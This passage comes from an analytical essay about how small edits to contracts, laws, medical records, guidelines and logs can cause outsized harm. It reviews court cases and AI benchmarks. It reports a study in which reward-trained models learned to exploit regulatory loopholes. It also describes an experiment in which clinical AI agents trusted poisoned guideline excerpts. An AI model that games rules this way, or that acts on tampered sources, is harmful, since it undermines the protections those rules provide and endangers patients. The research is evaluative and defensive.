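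The courts undid the deliberate edit and let the honest mistake stand. Three cases are far too few to show a pattern, but there is reason to expect this one, because fraud is a ground for correcting a text and carelessness usually isn't. Fraud can be hard to prove, though. Dayton-Hudson had Hand's admission and its own draft to compare with the signed version, and a company without either would have had a much weaker case.

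Hand's eleven words eventually failed in court, though a score based only on the contract's new wording would count them as a success. The ruling came three and a half years after the signing, and the ruling on the General Motors filing came more than six years after the mistake. An edit that a court eventually reverses can still tie up money and lawyers for years, so a fair measure of its consequences should include both the likely ruling and the time it takes to arrive.

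### Puzzles made from altered laws

In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that the defenders don't know about. In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) apply the idea to laws and test whether AI models can find such flaws in them. Both researchers work at Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, and the AI Security Institute helped fund the study.

A legal zero-day must meet five criteria. It must be a new discovery about how a law works, or how several laws work together. It must take effect immediately, without a lawsuit or an official decision. It must come from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new law doesn't count. It must seriously disrupt government or another function of society, and the disruption must take weeks or months to fix.

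Sadler and Sherburn's main example is the Australian dual citizenship crisis of 2017. Since 1901, section 44(i) of Australia's constitution has barred dual citizens from sitting in Parliament. But other countries' laws can make people citizens without their applying or even knowing. When people began to check, they found that several members of Parliament were not eligible. The government lost its Deputy Prime Minister and nearly lost its majority, and Sadler and Sherburn estimate that the disruption lasted about 18 months. They count the crisis as meeting all five criteria, though the second is arguable, because removing the Deputy Prime Minister required a High Court ruling.

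The crisis is an example of finding an existing flaw, since nobody had edited the constitution. In another of the paper's examples, New Zealand discovered in 2013 that officials had been administering oaths of office incorrectly, which invalidated numerous appointments. That flaw came from how officials carried out the law.

The test uses edits because using real undiscovered flaws would be dangerous. Volunteer lawyers each chose a set of laws in their own field, such as food safety, copyright or telecommunications. They identified the complicated provisions that the rest depended on, then looked for "load-bearing" clauses, where a minor change would have major consequences. They altered those clauses so that the new wording still looked sensible but the law no longer worked. One lawyer slightly narrowed some technical definitions. The new definitions matched the ordinary meaning of the words,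 but the law no longer covered a range of conduct that readers would expect to be illegal.

Each puzzle took a lawyer between three and ten hours to create, from choosing a set of laws to altering the clause. This is probably the study's most useful figure for high-leverage edits, because it roughly measures how long an expert needs to find and make one. Writing the change itself may have taken only a small part of that time.

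The models received the original legislation and the altered act, with instructions to act as reviewers for the office that drafts Australia's laws. They had to identify any serious failure and explain why it mattered. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, then compared each answer with the lawyer's explanation.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score of the six models, at 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 13.5 percentage points. The other five scored between 1.9 and 6.7 percent. All six intervals include zero. Sadler and Sherburn think the test can tell models apart, but these results don't support any ranking.

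The intervals are wide because there were few puzzles. The paper doesn't give the number, but the scores are consistent with nine puzzles, or a small multiple of nine. The three models that tried every puzzle ten times scored 10.00, 6.67 and 2.22 percent, which would be 9, 6 and 2 successes in 90 attempts. Repeating the attempts makes the score on each puzzle more reliable, but it doesn't show how a model would do on other laws.

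Scores can also be too low, because each puzzle has one correct solution and a model would get no credit for finding a different, genuine problem in the law. Real legislation is long and may well contain flaws its drafters don't know about. On the other hand, the lawyers cut the laws down to the relevant sections, which made the planted flaws easier to find than they would be in a full statute.

It is unclear how much searching the models had to do. If they had the original clauses, a word-by-word comparison would have revealed every change, and they would only have had to decide which one mattered. But Sadler and Sherburn worry that models might remember the real law and spot the alterations that way, so they tested only models without internet access. Memory would hardly matter if the models could see the original of every altered clause.

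The judge, o3, was also one of the six models tested, and it came second. Its grades matched those of lawyers on all 25 answers the lawyers had graded by hand. That is some evidence of accuracy, but a judge that gets one answer in ten wrong would still match all 25 about 7 percent of the time. Real successes are so rare here that wrongly accepting a few answers in every hundred could account for most of these scores.

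Sadler and Sherburn describe the models as performing far below human legal experts, but they didn't ask any lawyers to solve the puzzles. They write that the narrowed definitions would look unremarkable even to lawyers with some knowledge of the subject, so most lawyers might miss them too. All six models also date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are very weak evidence of what current models can do.

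The lawyers chose where to edit and made the changes themselves, as testers usually do when they plant flaws, so the models only had to detect each change and explain the damage it did.

### Planted flaws in contracts

Studies of contracts have larger samples than the legal puzzles, and they too mostly test whether AI notices the changes. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) is the largest, with just over 7,500 altered versions of real contracts and about three changes in each. The researchers used AI models to make the changes and to filter out weak changes.

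The ten kinds of flaw come from five basic faults: vague wording, missing text, misused terms, broken structure and contradictory statements. Each fault has two versions, one that makes the contract conflict with itself and one that makes it conflict with the law. Missing text can be especially expensive. Roy Choudhury and colleagues mention a construction contract for a casino hotel that left out a standard limit on damages. The omission cost the builder $14.5 million, more than twenty times its fee.

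In the simplest task, the model answers yes or no to whether a contract contains a discrepancy. On one of the two collections of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about 92 percent of the altered contracts (its recall), but only about 49 percent of the contracts it flagged were altered (its precision). If it read 100 altered contracts and 100 unaltered ones, roughly the mix that the reported scores imply, it would flag 92 of the altered contracts and about 96 of the unaltered ones.

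A program that answered yes every time, without reading the contracts, would have a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 50 percent. The model did slightly worse than that. If the test had not included unaltered contracts as controls, the model would have looked like a very good reviewer.

GPT-4o-mini flagged about half of the altered contracts but more than 80 percent of the unaltered ones. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would flag both at about the same rate, so something other than the planted flaws must have influenced its answers. The unaltered contracts are real documents that can have mistakes of their own, and a model that reports one is marked wrong. This weakness in the design could account for many of the false alarms, but it doesn't explain why the model flagged altered contracts less often.

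The label checks also had limits. One legal expert confirmed that the categories of flaw were realistic, but the three experts who checked individual changes specialized in language technology, not law. They checked 13,275 changes and accepted 98.6 percent as real contradictions. The paper describes this sample as a quarter of the dataset, but it is more than half of the 23,955 changes listed in the paper's table. The four models tested, which also included Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, were small or old even when the study came out. CLAUSE is therefore more useful for learning how to interpret a recall figure than for judging what the best models can do.

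*ContractScrub*, a benchmark that appeared at ICML in 2026, tests "scrubbing", the final read through a contract for slips such as a misused defined term or a reference to the wrong clause. Experienced lawyers, not AI models, prepared the flawed contracts.

In the original tests, only one model had a macro-average recall above 0.60. The researchers calculated recall for each category of error and then took the mean, so rare kinds of error count as much as common ones. Newer models have done little better. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report from the information company Thomson Reuters, gives scores of 65.4 percent for GPT-5.4, 61.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 51.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. The company created the benchmark and was also presenting its own model, which scored 56.3 percent. The open model it was built on scored 40.9 percent before the company's extra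 training, so this skill improves with training.

Models that miss a third of the errors are not safe as the only reviewer of a contract. But the score doesn't weigh errors by how much they matter. A reference to the wrong clause may be obvious and harmless, or it may remove a party's right to end the contract. A model that found every harmless slip but missed the few serious ones would get a high score and still be useless to a lawyer.

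Learning to spot planted flaws may not make a model good at judging what matters. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes an open model for Japanese law trained on 322 sound clauses that had been altered to include one-sided terms, such as unlimited liability for one party. The skill didn't carry over to checklists based on expert commentary, which asked what a clause would mean for a start-up that might later be sold or listed on a stock exchange. Every open model tested covered 17 to 27 percent of the points on the checklists, while Claude Opus covered about 48 percent. A clause that is harmless to one client can ruin another, so a model can't judge the consequences of an edit from the contract alone.

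Correcting a bad clause seems to be a separate skill from detecting one. *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas, 2026) recommends using one model to detect bad clauses and another to rewrite them, because different models are good at each task. A model's score on CLAUSE or ContractScrub is therefore a poor guide to how well it edits.

### Exploiting a rule without editing it

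Some people profit from a badly written rule without changing it. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a model would learn to do this if training rewarded it for good results under the rules. They built 72 simulated rule systems. They made 32 of these from real regulations by removing amendments that had closed loopholes. Another 20 are invented systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell those in fictional worlds.

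The model reads the rules and the scoring scheme and writes a plan, without being asked to look for loopholes. A second model works out which actions the plan involves and what score they would earn. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of plan more likely. Whenever a plan exploits a gap, the system adds an amendment to close it, so the model has to find another.

In the real regulations, the trained model rediscovered an average of 61 percent of the loopholes that the removed amendments had closed. In the invented and fictional systems, it found about 52 percent. In the simulation of drug patents, its first discoveries followed the order of real reforms. The first was a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, the next resembled a practice that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and later ones matched bills that Congress had not passed.

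Training contributed less than readers might infer from the headline. The same model without the extra training, writing the same number of plans, found 54 percent of the loopholes in the real regulations and 61 percent in the fictional systems, where it did better than the trained model. The real loopholes were also public knowledge, so the model may have read about some of them, but that can't fully explain the results, because it did about as well in the fictional systems.

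The study used a model to judge whether a plan matched a known loophole, and the model agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 pairs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may too readily count broad plans as matches. For example, one plan for buying cheap airline tickets combined several well-known tricks, and the model counted it as matching nine of the ten amendments in that simulation. The study trained only fairly small open models, so it doesn't show how well a leading model would do.

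Exploiting a loophole differs from making a high-leverage edit because the rule stays the same. The edit size is zero, as it was in the Australian crisis and for the agents that exploited smart contracts in SCONE-bench. An exploiter has to find an existing gap but needs no permission to change anything, whereas an editor can create the gap but must first get access to the text. Both have to see where a rule's wording fails to achieve its purpose, so the study is some evidence that models have an ability an editor would need, but not that they could choose the change with the largest effect.

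The study does include one kind of edit, the amendments that the system writes to close each loophole. Many of them didn't work. When the researchers continued training for 100 rounds in five of the simulations, the scores stopped rising early on, but the model kept finding loopholes. In the drug patent and credit card simulations, it kept using the same basic trick and adjusted its plans to the wording of each new amendment, because the amendments banned only a particular description of the trick. These edits had less effect than intended, which shows that it is hard to write an effective rule change even when the problem is known.

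### Whether the verdict changes when the rule does

Companies now use AI models to check whether their conduct complies with regulations. If a model applies the rule it is given, changing the rule should sometimes change its verdict. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, tested this on cases from 20 fields, including data protection, finance and the rules of online platforms. They gave five models each case with the rule that governed it, and asked whether the conduct complied. Then they kept the case the same and deleted the rule, replaced it with one from another field, or reversed its obligations by changing "must" to "must not" and "shall" to "shall not".

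On average, deleting the rule changed only 5 percent of the verdicts, reversing it changed 7 percent and replacing it changed 8 percent. The four general-purpose models were right in 90 to 92 percent of cases with the proper rule, and their accuracy was within four percentage points of that with no rule. They were evidently relying on the facts of the case, or on what they had learned in training. The fifth model, built to screen for unsafe content, was right about half the time and almost always answered that the conduct complied.

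Adding the single word "not" to an obligation reverses what the rule requires, but it usually made no difference to these models. One advantage is that someone who tampers with the rule in a company's database may achieve nothing. But the same system could keep applying the old rule after a legislature has properly changed it, and its high accuracy on familiar cases would not reveal the problem.

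Part of the result may have less worrying explanations. The cases come from enforcement records, and their descriptions may reveal the outcome. The prompts also included only the first 300 characters of each rule, which sometimes left out the part that mattered. Reversing a rule doesn't always reverse the correct verdict, so some of the unchanged answers may have been correct.

Replacing the rule changed more verdicts when the rule was decisive. Sadhu and colleagues picked out the cases in which deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in those cases replacing it changed between 73 and 100 percent of verdicts. This is partly a result of the selection, since a verdict that depends on having the right rule is likely to change when the model gets a wrong one. But it does show that the models can use the rule and don't ignore it everywhere.

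Results were similar for contracts. The researchers tested one model, Llama 3.3 70B, on deciding whether a contract excerpt supported or contradicted a statement. The statement took the place of the rule. Changes to the statement altered 32 percent of the model's answers, compared with 8 percent on the regulatory cases. The two texts are more closely linked in this task, and the model has less outside knowledge to rely on. Asking models to quote the relevant part of the rule before answering didn't significantly improve any of them, and it made one slightly worse.

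All five models are open and fairly old, and a current model may follow the supplied rule more closely. Until somebody checks, it would be risky to use a model to judge the consequences of edits to a law. The judges in the Maine case spent pages on a missing comma, but these models usually gave the same verdict even without the whole rule. A tester who relied on them would record most edits as harmless, including some that would change the result in court.

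## Small changes to medical records and guidelines

The timing of an edit matters a great deal in medicine because nobody can take back a dose that a patient has already received, whereas a court can restore the original terms of an altered contract. An edit to a record before a doctor decides on treatment can injure the patient, but a later edit can usually only hide what happened.

### Charts altered after the harm

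Most deliberate edits that reach the courts are attempts to hide something. *Charting Practices to Protect Against Malpractice* (Ghaith, Moore and colleagues, 2022) reviews malpractice cases involving medical records, including three in which somebody changed the chart after a patient came to harm.

In *Perry v. United States*, a five-week-old baby with a fever came to an emergency department twice in one day. The same doctor saw the baby both times and ordered none of the appropriate tests. The baby was diagnosed with meningitis on the third visit and suffered permanent neurological damage. The doctor altered the charts from the earlier visits to obscure the fever, but the changes were easily exposed in court, and the verdict was $20 million.

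In *Lei*, a 21-month-old child died after doctors were slow to diagnose a trapped hernia. Before the trial, somebody deleted a note that the child had been vomiting bile, which can be a sign of a blocked bowel. The verdict was $3.28 million.

The patient in *Buchanan v. Metrolina Medical Associates* developed shortness of breath and chest pressure during a long journey. The doctor ordered a chest X-ray, which showed nothing, and prescribed an antibiotic. The patient died the next day of a blood clot in the lung. The doctor then added to the chart that the patient had refused an electrocardiogram, that the cough was producing phlegm, and that the examination had included the calves, where such clots often start. The record's data showed when the doctor made these entries, and the case settled for $3 million.

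These sums mostly compensate for the injury, so they don't measure the consequence of the edit. A jury would probably have awarded the baby's family a lot of money even if the chart had been accurate. *Lei* is the clearest case of an edit that hurt the defence, because Ghaith and colleagues think the delay in diagnosis may have been reasonable, so the doctor might have won with the original note in place. In *Buchanan*, the new entries may even have been true. They were so damaging because the doctor wrote them after the patient's death, which looked like a cover-up.

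Ghaith and colleagues consider altered charts relatively easy to identify, because electronic records log nearly every change. But if an alteration hides a mistake, there may never be a lawsuit, so the alterations seen in court cases are a sample of those that failed to hide one.

### One wrong digit

In the same review, the edits that injured patients were accidents. In *Juno v. Amare*, a transcription service added a zero to an insulin dose in a discharge summary, changing 8 units to 80. The patient died, and the court awarded the family $140 million. In *Madigan v. Makavana*, a similar error dropped a zero, and a patient with a history of seizures received 150 milligrams of an anti-seizure drug instead of 1,500. The patient had a seizure that caused permanent damage, and the verdict was $11.2 million.

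*Walrath v. Smith* involved a mix-up between hypokalemia (too little potassium in the blood) and hyperkalemia (too much). The names differ by two characters, but the treatments are opposite. Staff told a patient with hypokalemia to take more potassium, then gave her written instructions for hyperkalemia. She followed the written instructions and went into cardiac arrest at home. The case settled for $100,000.

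Court awards are also a poor way to rank these errors by severity. A 91-year-old man died after an emergency department gave him a drug meant for another patient, and his case settled for $750,000. The insulin error also killed one person, but the award was almost 190 times as large.

An error in a medical record can also cause harm outside medical care. In *Young v. Women's Health*, a doctor recorded that a patient had a history of substance abuse. She denied it and supplied proof, but the entry stayed in her chart and an insurer refused her life insurance. She won $1.5 million. A test that counted only changes to treatment would score that entry as harmless.

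Most medical errors do little damage, because many are trivial and pharmacists, nurses and patients presumably catch many of the others. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, cite estimates that 237 million medication errors happen in England each year, of which 66 million could be clinically significant. Avoidable drug reactions contribute to about 1,700 deaths a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 errors. But these figures are averages over accidents, so we can infer very little from them about the harm from an edit by someone who knows which digit matters and which people are likely to check it.

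Such an edit would also be harder to notice because medical records already contain many honest mistakes. According to research that Ghaith and colleagues cite, 15 percent of emergency department notes contain a clinically significant transcription error.

### Altered scans

Medical records also include images. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues used AI to add signs of cancer to lung scans or remove them. Three radiologists who didn't know about the tampering misread nearly all of the altered scans. After a warning, they did better but still missed most of the changes. A program that screens for lung cancer also misread the altered scans.

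Three radiologists are a very small sample, and they read the scans for a study, with no real patient to examine or question. But the result fits the code review experiments, in which a warning helped but many reviewers still missed the flaw. A tumour edited out of a scan, like a sentence deleted from a document, leaves nothing to notice. Radiologists also look for disease, and normally have no reason to doubt that a scan shows what was in the patient's body.

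### How MEDEC works

Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and the University of Washington built MEDEC, the main public test of whether AI models notice errors in medical text. It consists of 3,848 clinical texts, of which 2,093 contain exactly one deliberately inserted error and 1,755 are error-free controls. Each error is a wrong diagnosis, a wrong next step in managing the patient, a wrong drug, another wrong treatment, or the wrong germ named as the cause of an infection.

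Most of the texts (3,360) come from exam questions for doctors, each of which describes a patient and offers several answers. Four annotators with medical backgrounds first discarded questions that were ambiguous or contained mistakes. They then wrote the right answer into the description to make a correct text, or a wrong answer to make a faulty one, and checked that each rewritten text was faithful to the original. The edits can be as small as one word. In a short example that Myles and colleagues reproduce, a person has an overactive enzyme that causes gout, but the faulty text says the disease is homocystinuria.

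The remaining 488 texts are real notes from three hospital systems in Washington state. Four medical students put errors into half of them by replacing a short medical phrase with a similar one that meant something else. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, and the student had to justify it in writing. Two annotators then reviewed every note, but only for information that could identify the patient. The paper doesn't describe anyone else checking the errors, or anyone checking the unaltered notes for mistakes made by the doctors who wrote them. As with the contracts in CLAUSE, a model that finds a real mistake in an unaltered note is marked wrong.

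A model has to flag whether a text contains an error, pick out the sentence with the error, and write a corrected sentence. The score for the first two tasks is accuracy, the share of texts the model gets right. Of the 925 test texts, 51 percent contain an error, so a program that flagged every text would score 51 percent on the first task.

The correction score is the average of three measures of how closely the model's sentence resembles the reference sentence. Like word error scores for transcripts, it can penalize differences in wording that don't change the meaning. In one example, the reference diagnosis is Bruton agammaglobulinemia, and several models wrote X-linked agammaglobulinemia, another name for the same disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the models at flagging errors and lowest at correcting them, apparently in part because it added long explanations. The two doctors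 who took the test scored 0.45 and 0.71 on correction, and the one with the lower score also wrote longer answers. The score probably reflects writing style as much as medical knowledge, since two qualified doctors got such different results.

### What the early scores concealed

When MEDEC came out, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest flagging accuracy of the models, at 70 percent. Two doctors scored 80 and 72 percent, and between them they marked 569 of the 925 texts. They both marked the same 242 texts, and Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* that they gave the same flag to only 69 percent of them. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the doctors would have agreed on about 63 percent. So they mostly made their mistakes on different texts, and two doctors reading the same text would probably catch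 errors that either would miss alone.

Accuracy counts missed errors and false alarms together. Both papers also report recall for each type of error, which we can combine with overall accuracy to calculate how often each model flagged an error-free text. Ahmed and colleagues prompted their models with ten worked examples similar to the note being checked.

| Model | Accuracy at flagging | Faulty texts flagged | Clean texts flagged |
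|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Ben Abacha and colleagues) | 70% | 63% | 22% |
| o1-preview (Ben Abacha and colleagues) | 67% | 95% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 (Ahmed and colleagues) | 73% | 67% | 21% |
| GPT-5 (Ahmed and colleagues) | 74% | 95% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are one point apart in accuracy, but they would perform very differently in a hospital. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 notes contain a serious error, in line with the figure for emergency departments. At these rates, GPT-5 would flag about 142 of the 150 but also about 408 sound notes, so roughly one flag in four would be right. GPT-4.1 would flag about 101 faulty notes and 179 sound ones. It would miss a third of the errors, but staff would have about half as many flags to read. Which model is better depends on how much harm a missed error does, and accuracy on a test where half the texts are faulty doesn't measure that.

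An error is also easier to find when the text is known to contain one. In the ordinary test, GPT-4.1 picked out the right sentence in about 62 percent of the faulty texts. When Ahmed and colleagues gave it only faulty texts, so it no longer had to decide whether there was an error, the figure rose to 79 percent. Models most often missed errors in patient management, where the reader has to connect facts from several sentences.

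### Newer scores

With MEDEC's original instructions, models from 2025 did no better than the first models tested. Myles and colleagues measured flagging accuracies of 67 percent for Grok 4 and GPT-5, 66 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 55 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then had GPT-5 repeatedly review its own mistakes on the training texts and rewrite the instructions. With the best version, GPT-5 reached 78.5 percent, between the two doctors' scores.

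Changing only the wording raised the same model's score by almost 12 points. A reader who saw only the first figure would have thought GPT-5 performed well below both doctors.

The real hospital notes were harder. With the new instructions, GPT-5's score on them rose from 58 to 73 percent, still below the doctors' 76 and 77 percent and the 75 percent that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored. Newer tests tend to leave these notes out, probably because researchers must sign an agreement to use them. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes only 597 exam-based texts from MEDEC among its 30 medical benchmarks. It also uses model judges instead of comparing answers with a reference sentence, and these judges should at least recognise two names for the same disease. GPT-5.2 did best on the open-ended tasks, which include MEDEC, but that ranking combines eleven tasks, so it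 is weak evidence of how well the model finds errors in notes.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MEDEC*, a database entry on 13 models tested on the same 597 texts, lists the test as not yet saturated, meaning that models have not reached the top of the scale. *MedGuards* (2026) describes a newer set, MedErrBench, which extends the approach beyond English with 2,506 texts in English, Chinese and Arabic.

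All of these flagging scores come from models that are now at least a generation old. Current models would very likely do better on the exam-based texts. Their performance on the hospital notes is harder to predict, because newer models have not reliably beaten older ones there.

### Choosing between a genuine guideline and an altered one

An error in a patient's record usually affects one patient, whereas an error in a guideline can affect everyone whose doctor follows it. Hospitals are beginning to use AI agents that look up guidelines before they answer. Relying on a trusted source is meant to keep the model from making things up, but it only works if the source is intact.

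Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, 2026) wrote 500 short cases about hospital patients, each with a clinical question. They paired each case with a genuine guideline excerpt and a copy containing one harmful or misleading change. There were ten kinds of change, including a missing drug warning, a wrong dose, a reversed recommendation and a made-up citation. Two doctors checked that each altered copy contained a single, clearly identifiable change. The researchers then showed each of 21 models the two excerpts in random order and asked which was more trustworthy, for a total of 10,500 choices.

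The models chose the altered excerpt 40.6 percent of the time. They did best when the altered excerpt was labeled as out of date, choosing it in only 12 percent of those cases. They did worst on changes to safety information, choosing the altered excerpt 61.7 percent of the time when a drug warning was missing and about 54 or 55 percent of the time when a dose was wrong or allergy information was missing.

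These breakdowns need some caution because the ten kinds of change total 12,002 choices and 5,616 failures, while the study reports 10,500 and 4,266 overall. Perhaps the researchers counted some cases under more than one kind, though the paper doesn't mention this. The gap between safety information and the out-of-date label is probably too large to be an artefact, but the exact figure of 61.7 percent may well be inaccurate.

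That figure, if roughly right, is odd because a model picking at random would be wrong only half the time. The higher error rate suggests that models were somewhat biased toward the excerpt without the warning, possibly because it read as a more direct answer to the question.

### The effect of the order

For anyone designing a test, the most useful result is that the order of the excerpts made more difference than anything else in the study, including which model was answering. The models chose correctly 82.3 percent of the time when the altered excerpt came second, but only 36.7 percent when it came first. Overall, they picked the first excerpt in about 73 percent of cases.

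The overall accuracy of 59.4 percent is therefore an average of two very different numbers, and it depends on the researchers having put the altered excerpt first about half the time. Accuracy would have been 82 percent if the genuine excerpt had always come first, and below chance if the altered one had. In a hospital, the order isn't random, because a search tool decides which document comes first.

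A better measure is how often a model would choose the genuine excerpt in both orders. Omar and colleagues showed each model each pair only once, so they couldn't calculate this, but their results set limits on it. The models failed in 63.3 percent of cases in one order and 17.7 percent in the other. If those failures never fell on the same pairs, the models would be right in both orders in 100 − 63.3 − 17.7 = 19 percent of cases. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, the share would be 36.7 percent. Tossing a coin each time would give 25 percent on average. So 59.4 percent overstates how often the models could tell the two excerpts apart.

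The models' explanations support the same conclusion. In 67 percent of the wrong choices, the model described the two excerpts as equivalent. In another 18 percent, it explained that it had chosen the first one. The test had no option for "I see no difference", so a model that had detected no difference still had to choose, and the test recorded its tendency to pick the first option as a medical judgment.

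The average over 21 models also hides large differences between them. They ranged from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, and 13 were ordinary open models, including several small or old ones that few hospitals would pick today. GPT-4o-mini chose the first excerpt 96 percent of the time, so its accuracy would have been close to 50 percent whatever the excerpts contained. The best model, DeepSeek Reasoner, was right in 78 percent of cases overall, but less than half the time on missing warnings and wrong doses.

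Newer models seem less sensitive to order, at least on ordinary exam questions. Warner and colleagues shuffled the answer options on a set of 100 medical questions. GPT-5.1's best and worst scores differed by 3 points when the order stayed the same and by 5 when it changed. For Grok 4, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Those effects are much smaller than the 46 points in the guideline study, but the tasks aren't comparable. Models fall back on position when they can't detect a difference between the options. That is usual with a small edit, but less likely when a model knows the answer to an exam question.

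### What the medical tests leave out

The guideline study was easier in one way than the task would be in practice, because the genuine text was available for comparison. An agent that retrieves only an altered guideline would have to notice from its own knowledge that a warning was missing. MEDEC is closer to that situation, because the model sees only one version of each note.

Both tests measure whether a model notices a mistake that somebody else has made, not whether it can work out where a change would do the most harm. This is also true of MEDEC's second task, in which the model picks out the faulty sentence. People chose the errors when they built the tests, but not for the harm they would do. The medical students had to pick errors that contradicted the rest of the note, which makes an error fair to test but also easier to catch. Neither test weights errors by severity, so a wrong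 diagnosis that the next blood test would correct counts the same as one that would kill the patient.

None of these medical benchmarks measures whether a model can find the most harmful change in a record or guideline. A high score on MEDEC would be weak evidence of that ability, because the harm often depends on facts outside the note, such as whether a pharmacist will question the dose. The insulin error in *Juno* was deadly because nobody who saw the extra zero stopped it.

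## Logs and other records of what was changed

A log is a list of events in the order they happened, usually with the time and the person or program responsible. Banks log payments, and computers log sign-ins. Electronic medical records log nearly every change, which has exposed some altered charts. Most entries go unread. People consult logs to learn about events they didn't see, as an auditor does at the end of the year or an investigator does after an accident.

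People who rely on a log often have no other evidence of what happened, so a single short entry can matter a great deal. Deleting one line from a log of a million lines is a tiny edit, but it leaves the log looking just as it would if the event had never happened. People also use logs to discover edits to everything else, as when missing approval records helped expose the 2003 Linux change. If an intruder can rewrite the log too, it is very weak evidence.

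### How a hash chain works

Paper records have some protection against tampering. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) gives the example of a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to add or remove an entry without leaving traces. However, someone can change a digital file without leaving any trace on the disk. Haber and Stornetta's solution uses hashes, which are checksums designed so that it is practically impossible to find two texts with the same hash.

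In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on the entry itself and on the code before it. For example, a made-up log of the temperature in a greenhouse has readings of 21, 19 and 23 degrees. Real hash functions are too long to work out by hand, so this example adds each reading to the previous code, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no previous code, so its calculation starts from 0.

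1. (0 + 21) × 37 = 777, so the first code is 777.
2. (777 + 19) × 37 = 29,452, so the second code is 452.
3. (452 + 23) × 37 = 17,575, so the third code is 575.

Now somebody changes the first reading from 21 to 22. Anyone who works through the log again gets three different codes:

| Entry | Code stored in the log | Code recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 777 | 814 |
| 2 | 452 | 821 |
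| 3 | 575 | 228 |

The second and third readings are unchanged, but their codes are wrong too, because each code depends on the one before it. In a log with a million entries, changing the first reading by one degree would make every later code wrong.

Somebody who controls the whole file could recompute all the codes, and the log would be consistent. To catch this, an auditor needs a copy of the last code, 575, kept somewhere the editor can't reach. That one short code covers the entire log, so it is easy to keep or even publish. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show Haber with the latest hash printed in the New York Times.

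The greenhouse rule would be useless in practice because it has only 1,000 possible codes, and readings of 21 and 1,021 give the same code. SHA-256, a common hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes.

Haber and Stornetta designed their chain for a company that certifies when documents existed. Each certificate includes the hash of a client's document and details from the previous certificate, and the company tells each client who came next. A sceptic can ask the next client for their certificate, then the client after that, and so on. The company can't add a backdated document, because it has already issued the certificates that would have to include its details. It could cheat only by inventing a chain of certificates longer than the sceptic is willing to check.

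They also suggest that a business could hash every document it creates in a day and have the list of hashes certified that evening. If one of the documents later turns out to be incriminating, nobody can alter it without being detected, and the list would show if it had been destroyed. This is a strong defence against small edits to records with large consequences, because an editor would have to predict by that evening which document will matter.

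A long chain is slow to check, since linking an old entry to the latest hash means working through everything in between. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arrange the hashes in a tree instead, so checking one entry among a million takes roughly 20 steps. They assume that the log's keeper may be dishonest, so auditors challenge the keeper to prove that particular entries are still there and that the log agrees with what they saw before. This protects events recorded before the keeper became dishonest, but only if someone does the auditing. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses trees of this kind (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*).

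*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes an AI agent log that combines chaining with a secret key. The researchers tampered with short logs 500 times, for example by changing, deleting or reordering entries, and the check caught every case. This is mathematically expected when the attacker doesn't have the key, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. Someone with the key could produce valid codes for false entries.

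### Entries that were false when written

A hash chain reveals later alterations, however small, but not whether an entry was true when it was added. It therefore can't flag a false entry from someone who has permission to add entries. In both of the following cases, the records were false from the start.

In August 2019, Jeffrey Epstein was in a unit of a federal jail in New York where staff had to count the inmates and make rounds every 30 minutes. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that on 9 August staff did no counts after 4 p.m. and no rounds after about 10:40 p.m., but filled in the forms as if they had (DOJ OIG, 2023). At about 6:30 the next morning, Epstein was found hanged in his cell. Prosecutors charged two employees with falsifying records, then dropped the charges after the two complied with an agreement.

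It is hard to say how much harm the false forms did. Epstein was alone and unwatched because nobody made the rounds. Leaving the forms blank would not have changed that by itself, but it might have prompted a supervisor to act. DOJ OIG also found that other employees had created false records on earlier dates, and prosecutors declined to charge them. Those entries may have looked much the same, so it is hard to judge an entry's consequences from its wording.

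The second case involves the electronic devices that record how long American truck drivers have been driving. In December 2022, a truck travelling at 65 to 70 miles per hour hit a much slower bus in Virginia, killing three people. The truck driver never braked. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, blamed fatigue from too much driving and too little sleep in its report, *Rear-End Collision between Combination Vehicle and Medium-Size Bus*. It found that the trucking company, Triton Logistics, had created accounts for fictitious drivers, which let real drivers exceed the legal limit on hours. In a lawsuit over the crash, Triton denied falsifying logs, Trucking Dive reports. The driver told investigators that such practices were not unique to Triton.

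A trucking company must be able to add drivers to its own system, so a hash chain would have accepted the fictitious accounts as valid entries. The NTSB recommended that the devices also record who edits driver logins, licence numbers and the list of active drivers, and when. That wouldn't stop a company from creating a false account, but investigators could find out who created it.

### Records damaged by accident

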